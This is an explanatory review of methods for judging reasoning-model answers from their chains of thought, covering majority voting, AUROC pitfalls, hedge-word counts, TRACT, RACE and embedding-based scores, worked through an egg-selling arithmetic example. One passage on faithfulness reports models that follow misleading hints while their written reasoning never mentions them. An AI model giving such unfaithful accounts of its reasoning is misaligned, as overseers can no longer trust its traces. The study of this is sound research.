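# Verifying language-model answers from the structure of their reasoning at inference time

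## What is being checked and how a checking method is scored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. This working, called the trace or the chain of thought, tends to improve accuracy on problems that take several steps. Verification at inference time means using the trace as evidence to estimate whether the model's answer is correct, while the model is in use and nobody has the right answer to hand. Most methods reduce this evidence to one number, the score, where a higher score means that the answer is more likely to be right. People use the score to pick among several answers to one problem or to decide whether to trust an answer at all, and a method needs a different test for each use.

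### One problem, two traces

Take a small problem, close to the one that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, use as their illustration. A farmer collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does the farmer make per day? Suppose a model answers twice:

- Trace A: 16 − 3 = 13. 13 − 4 = 9. 9 × 2 = 18. The answer is $18.
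- Trace B: 16 − 3 = 13. 13 × 2 = 26. The answer is $26.

Trace A is correct, and trace B leaves out the baking. Each equation here is one step, but some methods divide a trace by sentence and others by single inference.

The model writes a trace one token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can lead to both traces. If the model has just written "13" at the start of the second step and gives a probability of 0.7 to a minus sign and 0.3 to a multiplication sign, about seven in ten runs from that point will continue with the minus sign, as in trace A.

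A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.84 and 0.16. As T approaches zero, the software comes closer to always picking the most probable token (greedy decoding), so asking the same question again adds little.

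The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability: about −0.36 for the minus sign and −1.20 for the multiplication sign. Values closer to zero mean more probable tokens. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole trace is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which becomes absurdly small over thousands of tokens, whereas log-probabilities simply add. To compare traces of different lengths, researchers often take the average per token:

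(1/K) × Σ log P(token k | question, earlier tokens)

where K is the number of tokens in the trace.

### Majority voting

The simplest way to use several traces is to let them vote. Wang and colleagues proposed sampling many traces for one problem at a temperature above zero, setting the working aside, and returning the most common final answer. They called this self-consistency, and majority voting is the other common name. In symbols, the winner is the answer *a* with the largest value of

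Σ 1[aᵢ = a]

where the bracket is 1 if trace *i* ends in *a* and 0 if it does not. With 40 traces per problem from PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

Their explanation is that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. The right answer can therefore win without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. If three traces out of ten end in $18 and the other seven end in $26, $26, $32, $24, $12, $20 and $10, then $18 wins with three votes. But if four of those seven had made trace B's mistake, $26 would win. When a wrong answer is the model's most likely answer, more sampling makes it more likely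 to win the vote. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* that this typically happens on problems the model gets right less than half the time, which are also the ones where it most needs help.

The winning answer's share of the vote can serve as a score, but a rather coarse one. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* that shares computed from a handful of votes often tie, and that every extra vote requires generating another full trace. A common refinement is weighted majority voting, in which each trace's vote is weighted by a score for that trace. Much of the research on verification since 2022 amounts to a search for better weights.

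### Correct, valid, faithful

So far "right" has meant that the final answer matches the truth, but a trace can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. A model might write 16 − 3 = 12, then 12 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18. The two errors cancel out, so the answer is still $18. A trace is valid only if every step is correct and follows from what came before. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures validity and answer correctness separately. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found reasoning errors in 24 of 154 correctly answered physics problems.

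Researchers call a trace faithful if it shows how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one where the question influences the answer only through the written reasoning. Suppose the egg problem came with a note that the teacher got $18. The model could take its answer from the note and still write trace A. The answer would be correct and every step valid, but the trace would be a poor account of where the answer came from. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found a similar problem after giving 12 open-weight models questions with misleading hints. In 11.8% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, neither its reasoning nor its answer mentioned it.

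Checking the steps of a trace can't show whether the trace is faithful, that is, whether it records the computation behind the answer. Puduppully and colleagues note that an invalid trace does not prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally, and that their experiments do not measure faithfulness.

Most verification methods predict only whether the answer is correct, and one likely reason is that the labels are easy to produce. A program can compare a final answer with an answer key, but finding a faulty step takes an expert, and experts disagree. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read the same 18 physics traces and marked the first step that made a false claim about the problem, the science or the trace's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and dropping it didn't count as an error. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer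 was correct and 86% of the time on whether the trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

### What a checker has to work with

The information a checking method can use depends on its access to the model. Black-box access provides only the model's text. Grey-box access adds token probabilities. White-box access includes the model's weights and its activations, which are the values computed inside the network as it runs. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues count token probabilities as white-box, but the grey-box category is useful because some companies return log-probabilities while keeping the model itself private.

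A checking method can use four kinds of evidence, and the egg problem can illustrate all of them. The first is the text, including its wording, its length and whether it backtracks. The second is the token probabilities, such as the 0.7 for the minus sign. A method may use the probability of the token the model wrote, or it may use token confidence, which is how concentrated the whole next-token distribution is at that position. Either measure requires at least grey-box access.

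A third kind is a graph of the steps, with an arrow from each step to the steps that rely on it. In trace A, 9 × 2 relies on 13 − 4, which relies on 16 − 3. In trace B, no step uses the 4 eggs for baking, which a checker might catch. A checker can draw this graph from the text alone, but it needs white-box access to graph the model's internal computation.

Finally, regeneration involves cutting a trace partway, such as trace A after "13", and having the model write the rest again to see whether it reaches the same answer, $18. The rate at which an answer reappears is its prefix consistency. Regeneration requires no probabilities, but it does require prefill, the ability to supply the opening of the model's own output and have the model continue from there.

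### Counting an AUROC by hand

To test a score, researchers compute it for answers already known to be right or wrong. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score, with ties counted as half.

Suppose three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer has the higher score in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, here 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair. Random scores give an AUROC of around 0.5 and perfect scores give 1. An AUROC clearly below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher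 than correct ones.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all five by ten would leave it at 5/6. A high AUROC therefore does not guarantee calibration, which would require, for example, that answers with a score of 0.9 be right 90% of the time.

### Hard problems and wrong answers

The trouble starts when the pairs mix different problems. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, have an example that is small enough to check. A model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the easy question right nine times and the hard question right once. A score gives 1 to every answer to the easy question and 0 to every answer to the hard one. Pool all twenty answers and there are 10 × 10 = 100 pairs:

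- In 81 pairs, a correct answer to the easy question meets a wrong answer to the hard one and has the higher score.
- In 18 pairs, both answers belong to the same question. All are ties, worth 9 in total.
- In 1 pair, the only correct answer to the hard question meets the only wrong answer to the easy one, and has the lower score.

The total is 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.9. Despite this high AUROC, the score can't help anyone choose among the ten answers to a question, because it is identical for all of them. The AUROC for either question alone is 0.5.

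Pooling can also make a good score look bad. Suppose a score gives correct and wrong answers 2 and 1 on the easy question, and 4 and 3 on the hard one. It separates right from wrong perfectly on each question, but its pooled AUROC is 0.19, because it ranks the wrong answer higher in all 81 pairs that compare a correct answer to the easy question with a wrong answer to the hard one. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) compares the effect to Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds within each group can reverse when the groups are combined, and warns that pooling can flip the order of two methods.

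Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relationship as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC on same-problem pairs) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC on different-problem pairs)

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both answers belong to the same problem. It is 0.18 in the two-question example and far smaller on real benchmarks, which have dozens or hundreds of problems. Zhou and colleagues tested a token-confidence score on five models and three benchmarks, and on average 99.05% of the pairs combined answers to different problems. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, but the AUROC on same-problem pairs was only 0.583. If a study samples only one trace per problem, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC does not measure whether the score separates good attempts from bad ones at the same problem.

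Problem difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut scored each of 192,315 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by the success rate of the *other* attempts at the same problem, without using the trace itself, and got an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published type of predictor, a small classifier that uses the model's activations over the first four tokens to guess whether an attempt will succeed. Its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496, which is chance level, within problems. The within-problem figure covers only one fairly small model and the 22 mathematics problems with enough failures to analyse, and a follow-up check found a weak signal slightly later in the traces.

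The remedy is within-problem AUROC: compute the AUROC separately for each problem that has both correct and wrong answers, then average over problems. Difficulty can't contribute, since it is the same for every answer in the comparison. (Some researchers put all the same-problem pairs in one pot instead, which gives more weight to problems with an even mix of right and wrong answers. For Zhou and colleagues' score, averaging over problems gives 0.615 where the pot gives 0.583.)

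Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, made the case for within-problem measurement with a thought experiment. A model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and a score gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated, and as a set of voting weights it is useless. They then compared four ways of obtaining a model's confidence in its own answer, averaged over nine models and four benchmarks:

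| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error (lower is better) | Same-problem pairs in the right order | Traces saved in weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates its answer 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model rates its answer from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response, adjusted for length | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of "1" in the 0-or-1 rating | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

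The last column shows the saving over plain majority voting at the same accuracy, for a budget of ten weighted traces. The best-calibrated score gives the smallest saving, while sorting the four methods by how well they rank pairs of answers to the same problem also sorts them by saving. Four methods is a small sample, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it, because a vote only compares answers to one problem. Iwase and colleagues use within-problem AUROC for the same reason.

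A weighted vote can pick the wrong answer even when the weights rank the traces perfectly. Zhou and colleagues describe five traces, four of which share a wrong answer. If the correct trace has a weight of 2 and the wrong ones have a weight of 1 each, the correct trace ranks first, but the wrong answer wins the vote by 4 to 2.

Pooled AUROC is still useful for deciding which answers to hand over to a person, because it helps to know which problems are hard. But a high pooled AUROC doesn't show that the method measures anything about the reasoning unless its score also beats a prediction made from the question alone.

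### Accepting some answers and rejecting others

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A rule accepts every answer that scores above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Say it accepts 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which is 72 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. The share of all answers that the rule accepts is its coverage (80/100 = 80%), and the accuracy among accepted answers is its selective accuracy (72/80 = 90%). Accepting 80 answers at random would give 80% accuracy on average, so the rule adds ten percentage points. However, 8 of the 20 answers it rejects are correct.

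Raising the threshold usually lowers coverage and increases accuracy. To avoid judging a method at one arbitrary threshold, *TrAC* (2026) reports AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, alongside AUROC. AURC summarizes the error rate among accepted answers across coverage levels, and lower is better.

Selective accuracy also depends heavily on how often the model was right to begin with. If *p* is the share of correct answers, and the rule accepts a share *c* of the correct ones and *w* of the wrong ones, then

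selective accuracy = pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

On harder questions, where the model is right only 40% of the time, the same rule (*c* = 90%, *w* = 40%) accepts 36 correct and 24 wrong answers out of 100. Selective accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, but the AUROC of the accept-or-reject decision stays at 0.75.

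## Wording and step patterns in the written reasoning

The text of a trace is the easiest evidence to collect because it requires only black-box access. A program can measure how often "maybe" appears, how many questions the trace contains, and how long its steps are. Several groups have found that such measurements predict wrong answers better than chance. It is much harder to tell whether they reflect bad reasoning or just hard problems.

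### Words that go with wrong answers

The idea goes back to Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*. They had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answer 4,428 mathematics problems from the benchmark Omni-MATH and 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where both models got only about 9% right. They calculated each common word's relative accuracy by dividing the accuracy of the reasoning traces containing it by the model's average accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 72.5% of Omni-MATH, and "guess" had a relative accuracy of 0.42 there, so traces containing "guess" were right only about 30% of the time. "Complexity", "stuck" and "hard" were also associated with lower accuracy, but no word reliably indicated a correct answer.

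They then tried a very crude rule that calls an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the five worst words. The correlation between the rule's verdicts and the truth (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.065 and 0.085 for a cut-off on the model's own stated confidence. The words came from the same two benchmarks used to test the rule, so I expect somewhat lower correlations on a new benchmark.

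The longer list of 25 bad words mixes expressions of doubt ("likely", "probably", "possibly") with words like "four", "positions", "constraints" and "combination". The latter look like the vocabulary of counting problems, and both models did much worse on discrete mathematics (58% and 55%) than on algebra (78% and 76%), so some of the words may identify a type of problem rather than a state of doubt. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues concede that the markers might only be more common around harder problems. Each model answered each question once, so their data can't show whether this is the case.

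Later work refined the counting. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, divide the number of hedges in a trace (such as "perhaps") by the number of checking phrases (such as "let me check") plus one:

hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checks + 1)

A trace with three hedges and two checks scores 3/(2 + 1) = 1, and one with three hedges and no checks scores 3/(0 + 1) = 3. The wording of doubt differs between models, so the method builds a separate word list for each model from 90 unlabelled traces. Over seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the ratio had an average AUROC of 0.751, about the same as the model's stated confidence (0.745), and combining the two raised it to 0.790. Traces with no hedges were right 96.1% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for all traces, but only a quarter of traces had no hedges. That share ranged from 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53.3%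 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which return summaries rather than raw traces. Pandey and colleagues did not test the effect of prompting a model to stop hedging.

Hedges in the final answer are much less useful than hedges in the trace. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

### Doubt or difficulty

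*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared traces from several models on the same puzzles, with statistical controls for the puzzle, the model and the length of the trace. On a set of visual puzzles called H-ARC, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedge markers per 1,000 characters than right ones. On Cortes, a relational-reasoning task, wrong traces were instead more repetitive. Their share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher, though each model made only five to eight errors there. So wording carries some information about correctness beyond the difficulty of the puzzle. But each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between models and doesn't show that hedging separates one model's right attempts at a puzzle from its wrong ones.

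Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested how much the wording of a model's answer adds to a prediction made from the question alone. They fitted a simple classifier to surface features of the question text, then added the same kind of features from the model's attempt at an answer: hedges, "because", "wait", the 25 bad words, length, and the density of digits. AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.858 on scientific coding problems, from 0.634 to 0.756 on the MATH dataset, and only from 0.635 to 0.657 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro. The gain varies widely across these datasets, and some of it may come from length, which is a predictor in its own right. Surface features of a question are also a poor measure of its difficulty, so some of the gain attributed to wording probably reflects how hard the question is.

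### How TRACT counts

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACT, which uses word lists but also measures how the wording changes over the course of a trace and how much it differs between traces. The model answers each problem ten times at temperature 0.3, and TRACT turns the ten traces into one score for the problem. The method is based on the idea that correct reasoning settles as it proceeds, while incorrect reasoning wanders. A higher TRACT score means that the answer is more likely to be *wrong*, whereas higher scores usually mean that an answer is more likely to be right.

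A program first cuts each trace into steps. It splits at blank lines, or at list items if there are no blank lines, or at single line breaks if there are neither. It discards fragments under five characters and any step that states the final answer, such as "Final Answer: 18". A step is therefore closer to a paragraph than to an inference, and the same reasoning with different line breaks would get different counts.

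TRACT then computes eleven features in three blocks. A plus sign means that a larger value raises the error score.

| Block | Feature | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Question marks per step | + |
| Coherence | Words per step | + |
| Coherence | Share of steps no longer than the step before | + |
| Structure | Hedge slope: growth in hedge words along the trace | + |
| Structure | Share of steps containing a colon | − |
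| Structure | Words in the longest step | − |
| Structure | Number of steps in the longest of the ten traces | + |
| Structure | Growth in the variance of step length | + |
| Content | Difference in vocabulary between traces at the middle step | + |
| Content | Difference in vocabulary between traces at the last step | + |
| Content | Share of steps repeating a capitalised word from the step before | + |

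Most of the signs follow from the guiding idea. Colons get a minus sign because they tend to introduce cases and lists, which suggest organised work. The two step-length features have opposite signs, though, because a long average step counts as rambling and a single very long step counts as concentrated reasoning.

Three of the formulas are worth writing out. With K traces, where trace *k* has Tₖ steps, and step *i* of that trace contains *q* question marks and *h* hedge words:

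question rate = (1/K) × Σₖ (1/Tₖ) × Σᵢ q

hedge slope = (1/K) × Σₖ [slope of the best-fitting line through *h* against position i/Tₖ]

vocabulary difference = average over all pairs of traces of (1 − shared words / all words)

In the last formula, "shared words" is the number of distinct words that appear in both steps, and "all words" is the number that appear in at least one.

### A five-step trace

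Here is a new attempt at the egg problem, with the announcement of the answer already gone:

1. The farmer collects 16 eggs and eats 3.
2. That leaves 16 − 3 = 13.
3. Does the baking come out of these 13?
4. Maybe the 4 baking eggs are counted already.
5. Hmm, perhaps they are, so 13 × 2 = 26.

There is one question mark in five steps, so the question rate is 1/5 = 0.2.

For the hedge slope, "maybe", "hmm" and "perhaps" are all on TRACT's list of hedge words, so the counts per step are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The positions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Both sets of numbers happen to average 0.6. To get the slope, multiply each position's distance from the average by the matching count's distance from the average, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared position distances:

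(0.24 + 0.12 + 0 + 0.08 + 0.56) / (0.16 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.16) = 1.00 / 0.40 = 2.5

The slope is positive, so the doubt grows. With the counts in the opposite order (2, 1, 0, 0, 0), the trace would have the same number of hedges but a slope of −2.5, which counts as a good sign in TRACT. A plain count of hedges can't distinguish the two traces.

Measuring vocabulary difference requires at least two traces. Traces A and B, introduced at the start, ended with the calculations "9 × 2 = 18" and "13 × 2 = 26". Splitting these at spaces gives seven distinct items, of which they share three (×, 2 and =), so the difference is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57.

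### Scaling and the gate

A question rate of 0.2 and a longest trace of 14 steps are on different scales, so TRACT subtracts the median from each feature and divides by the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). If the median question rate were 0.05 and the interquartile range 0.1, a rate of 0.2 would become 1.5. TRACT then limits the scaled values to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme trace can't dominate. Within a block, all features have weights of the same size. None of this requires labelled answers, but it does require a batch of other problems from which to calculate the medians and interquartile ranges.

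The blocks then combine as follows:

score = structure + (1 − α) × (coherence + content)

α = exp(−(w − 28)² / 100)

where *w* is the average number of words per step. This is the gate. Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that a question mark means something different in terse working than in flowing prose, where a writer may pose a question only to answer it. At 28 words per step, α is 1 and only the structure block counts. At 18 words it is 0.37. The toy trace averages about 8 words per step, which gives 0.02, so all three blocks count almost in full.

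However, the formula is symmetrical, so traces with 48 words per step also get an α of 0.02. These traces are more like prose than those with 28 words per step, yet the gate includes the coherence and content blocks again, which doesn't fit its purpose.

### RACE: comparing the reasoning and the answers

Checking whether answers agree can miss errors that reading the traces might catch. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, give the example of a question asking for the headquarters city of a multinational company founded by one Robert Smith. Three of four responses give the same wrong answer, New York, but one trace gets there through Smith Barney, another through a company given as Smith & Nance, and the third through Ogilvy.

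Their method, RACE, starts from an identity in information theory:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q)

The left side is the total uncertainty about the reasoning R and answer A, given the question Q. It equals the uncertainty about the reasoning, plus the uncertainty about the answer, minus the information that the two share. RACE estimates each term from one main response and five extra samples. Before that, a small language model (the extractor) receives the question, the answer and the trace, and writes out only the steps that lead to that answer. The score is the sum of four numbers, and again higher means more likely to be wrong:

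- **Contradiction between traces.** For each step in the main trace, a classifier estimates the probability that each of the other traces contradicts it. Steps that matter more to the answer get more weight.
- **Spread of the answers.** This groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, much as semantic entropy does.
- **Misfit.** Given the main trace's reasoning, how uncertain is the extractor about the words of each sampled answer?
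- **Abandoned material.** This is the share of names and other entities in the raw trace that are missing from the extracted steps.

On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts, RACE had an AUROC of 0.767 to 0.810 across seven reasoning models. This was 0.013 to 0.038 better than using the spread of the answers alone, so most of the performance was available without reading the reasoning. But the contradiction score alone did about as well as the answers alone, with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.798 on five of the models. Without the extraction step, checking the raw traces against each other for contradictions gave only 0.539 to 0.663. Long traces contain many detours, and a detour in one trace can easily contradict a detour in another.

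The extractor's input includes the answer, so extracts from two traces with different answers will tend to support different conclusions. The contradiction score may therefore still partly measure disagreement between answers.

### FORCE and REMOVE

Zollicoffer and colleagues devised two tests for this kind of dependence. FORCE replaces the final answer in every response with the correct one, in uniform wording, and leaves the reasoning unchanged. REMOVE deletes the announcement of the answer. Both tests keep the original labels, so a response that was wrong still counts as wrong. They argue that if a method evaluates the reasoning, its AUROC should barely change.

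The comparison covered TRACT, RACE and six other methods on five models and four benchmarks: tracking objects through a series of swaps, graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and judging causal claims (CausalT5K). Every method used the same ten samples per problem. The table shows a few of the more informative results, with AUROC under FORCE first and under REMOVE second. Answer repetition measures how often the samples match exactly, and semantic agreement is a rescaled version of semantic entropy.

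| Task and model | Answer repetition | Semantic agreement | RACE | TRACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object tracking, Gemma-3-27B | 0.500 / 0.597 | 0.500 / 0.622 | 0.762 / 0.547 | 0.770 / 0.770 |
| Object tracking, Nova Pro | 0.500 / 0.347 | 0.500 / 0.346 | 0.409 / 0.466 | 0.446 / 0.446 |
| GPQA Diamond, Gemma-3-27B | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.243 / 0.590 | 0.739 / 0.739 |
| MATH-500, Nemotron-30B | 0.500 / 0.580 | 0.500 / 0.797 | 0.592 / 0.689 | 0.671 / 0.627 |

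TRACT had the highest AUROC of the eight methods in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark under FORCE, and in 14 under REMOVE. But on object tracking it scored below chance with Amazon's Nova Pro (0.446) and barely above chance with GPT-OSS-120B (0.536). RACE's AUROC ranged from 0.243 to 0.762 under FORCE alone.

### How much the tests prove

The FORCE column is all 0.500s because when every response ends in the same answer, agreement between answers is perfect on every problem and all the scores tie. These methods clearly use the answers, which are good evidence in normal use. FORCE shows what a score depends on, but it doesn't measure how good the score is.

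The test is harder to interpret for RACE. If trace B, which argued for $26, now ends in $18, its reasoning and answer no longer match, but only because the original answer was wrong. FORCE has in effect leaked the label to any method that compares the two, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the method reads the reasoning carefully. The extractor also receives the substituted ending and looks for steps that lead to it, so every part of the score that uses the extract can shift at once. I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from either the 0.762 or the 0.243.

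TRACT passes partly because it deletes the announcement before it counts anything. Changing or removing the announcement should therefore make no difference, and identical pairs like 0.770 / 0.770 are expected. It is more surprising that the AUROC changes in some cases. With Nemotron-30B on MATH-500, TRACT scored 0.764 on the unmodified traces but 0.671 under FORCE and 0.627 under REMOVE. Its filter presumably misses some of the ways models announce an answer.

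Deleting the announcement leaves the answer in the trace. Traces A and B still end in "9 × 2 = 18" and "13 × 2 = 26", and the difference in vocabulary at the last step picks up the 18 and the 26. TRACT's content block, which includes this feature, reached 0.803 on MATH-500 without the other two blocks. Some of that score may well come from measuring answer agreement indirectly. The 0.797 for semantic agreement under REMOVE also suggests this.

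The biggest gap is that neither test controls for problem difficulty. FORCE and REMOVE would not change a score computed from the question alone. TRACT and RACE each produce one score per problem, so neither has a within-problem AUROC. TRACT's features may well reflect the quality of the reasoning, but they could also reflect models' tendency to ramble and disagree more on hard problems. Because TRACT gives a single score for all ten answers, it also can't be used to choose among them.

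Zollicoffer and colleagues call the tests necessary but not sufficient, and say that passing them does not prove that a method checks the logic of each step.

### Adding answer agreement back in

Combining TRACT with a measure of agreement between answers should help if TRACT mostly measures something else. Zollicoffer and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to TRACT and one other score at a time, using unmodified traces, and tested it on held-out problems. With the best second score for each benchmark, the average AUROC was higher than TRACT's alone by 0.054 (Gemma-3-27B) to 0.200 (Nova Pro).

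Choosing the best score to pair with TRACT after seeing the results overstates the benefit of combining them. Pairing TRACT with answer repetition in every case still raises AUROC by an average of 0.028 to 0.200. With LLaMA-3-70B on MATH-500, AUROC rose from 0.754 to 0.916. With Nova Pro on object tracking, where TRACT alone was worse than chance, it rose from 0.446 to 0.717. The object-tracking results look unstable, though, because pairing TRACT with a text-similarity score gave 0.201 there, and a fitted classifier shouldn't do that much worse than guessing unless it had very few examples of one kind to learn from.

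All of these gains are over TRACT alone, so answer agreement adds a good deal to TRACT. Someone who already has ten samples and can count matching answers would want to know how much TRACT improves on counting alone, but the tables don't give the AUROC of answer repetition alone for the unmodified traces.

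## The path and shape of the reasoning in embedding space

TRACT compares steps by counting shared words, so it would treat "the farmer eats three eggs" and "breakfast uses up 3" as entirely different. An embedding model is meant to avoid this problem. It turns text into a long list of numbers that serve as coordinates, and it is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Embedding a trace piece by piece therefore gives a series of points. Researchers have tried to predict good reasoning both from where this series leads and from the shape it forms. Both approaches need only black-box access.

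### From windows to points

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues cut each trace into overlapping windows of 30 words, with a new window every 15 words. A 90-word trace gives five windows: words 1–30, 16–45, 31–60, 46–75 and 61–90. A Google embedding model turns each window into a list of 3,072 numbers, and does the same with each answer option of a multiple-choice question. The distance between a window *z* and an option *y* is

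cosine distance = 1 − (z · y) / (|z| |y|)

where z · y multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and |z| and |y| are the lengths of the two lists as arrows in space. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

The model that writes the traces sees the question but not the options. It answers four times at temperature 0.7. For each trace, the method measures the distance from the second-to-last window to every option, then averages over the four traces to get one distance D per option. The option with the smallest D is the method's pick. (Boubnovski Martell and colleagues skipped the last window because they expected it to restate the model's answer.) A softmax then turns the distances into a score:

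score = exp(β × D of the closest option) / Σ exp(β × D of each option)

The only parameter, β, was fitted on questions with known answers. A negative β means that closer options are more likely to be right.

Suppose option A's distances in the four traces are 0.28, 0.31, 0.29 and 0.32, which average 0.30, and options B, C and D average 0.34, 0.36 and 0.40. With β = −25, about the fitted value for Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical questions, the four exponentials are in the ratio 1 : 0.37 : 0.22 : 0.08. The method picks A with a score of 1/1.67, or about 0.60. The score depends on how much closer the chosen option is than the others, so if B, C and D averaged 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 instead, the method would still pick A, but with a score of only 0.35.

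The score was tested on MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and on GPQA Diamond. The last column gives the AUROC of four other features combined: two measures of agreement between the four answers, the average distance between neighbouring windows, and whether Gemini and Claude gave the same answer.

| Benchmark and model | Questions kept | Geometric score | Four other features |
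|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,272 of 1,273 | 0.821 | 0.577 |
| MedQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,271 of 1,273 | 0.753 | 0.519 |
| GPQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 117 of 198 | 0.710 | 0.560 |
| GPQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 187 of 198 | 0.750 | 0.605 |

The analysis dropped 81 of Gemini's GPQA questions because a follow-up prompt failed to condense at least one of the four traces for each into a short answer. If these failures were more common on confusing questions, the remaining 117 are not typical.

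The last column also makes voting look worse than it is. It tests whether agreement between the model's own answers predicts that the option *picked by geometry* is right, which agreement isn't meant to predict. When the vote share was used to predict whether the winning answer was right, four-sample voting had an AUROC of 0.690 for Gemini and 0.747 for Claude on GPQA, close to the geometric score.

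### The last window on GPQA

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also refitted β using one window position at a time. On GPQA, β was −43.4 for Gemini and −28.8 for Claude at the second-to-last window, but +22.1 and +23.7 at the last one. A positive β means closer options are less likely to be right. On MedQA and MMLU-Pro, β stayed strongly negative at the last window.

Their explanation is that the model gives its answer at the end, so the last window lies close to whichever option the model chose, whether or not that option is correct. This could explain a weaker signal, but not a reversed one. Majority voting was right on 78% of the retained GPQA questions for Gemini and 70% for Claude, so a window close to the model's own answer should usually be close to the right option. Yet the option closest to the last window was right only 21% of the time for Gemini and 22% for Claude, which is worse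 than guessing among four options. Something other than the model's choice seems to determine which option is closest.

The signal seems to sit late in the trace, though not always at the same window. They describe the second-to-last window as the best position in all six combinations of benchmark and model, but on GPQA, β was more strongly negative one window earlier (−48.9 and −39.1), and for Claude on MedQA it was more strongly negative at the last window. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the model's activations, which require white-box access. Early steps look much the same whether the answer turns out right or wrong, and the paths separate in the later steps.

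### Candidate answers and matching words

The method requires candidate answers from outside the trace. When Boubnovski Martell and colleagues measured distances to the model's own condensed answers instead of the official options, AUROC on GPQA fell from 0.710 to 0.437 for Gemini and from 0.750 to 0.319 for Claude. Measuring distances to the end of the model's reasoning gave 0.479 and 0.450, respectively. To score an answer to an open question, a person or another model would first have to supply plausible alternatives. The set-up is also artificial, because a multiple-choice question normally comes with its options.

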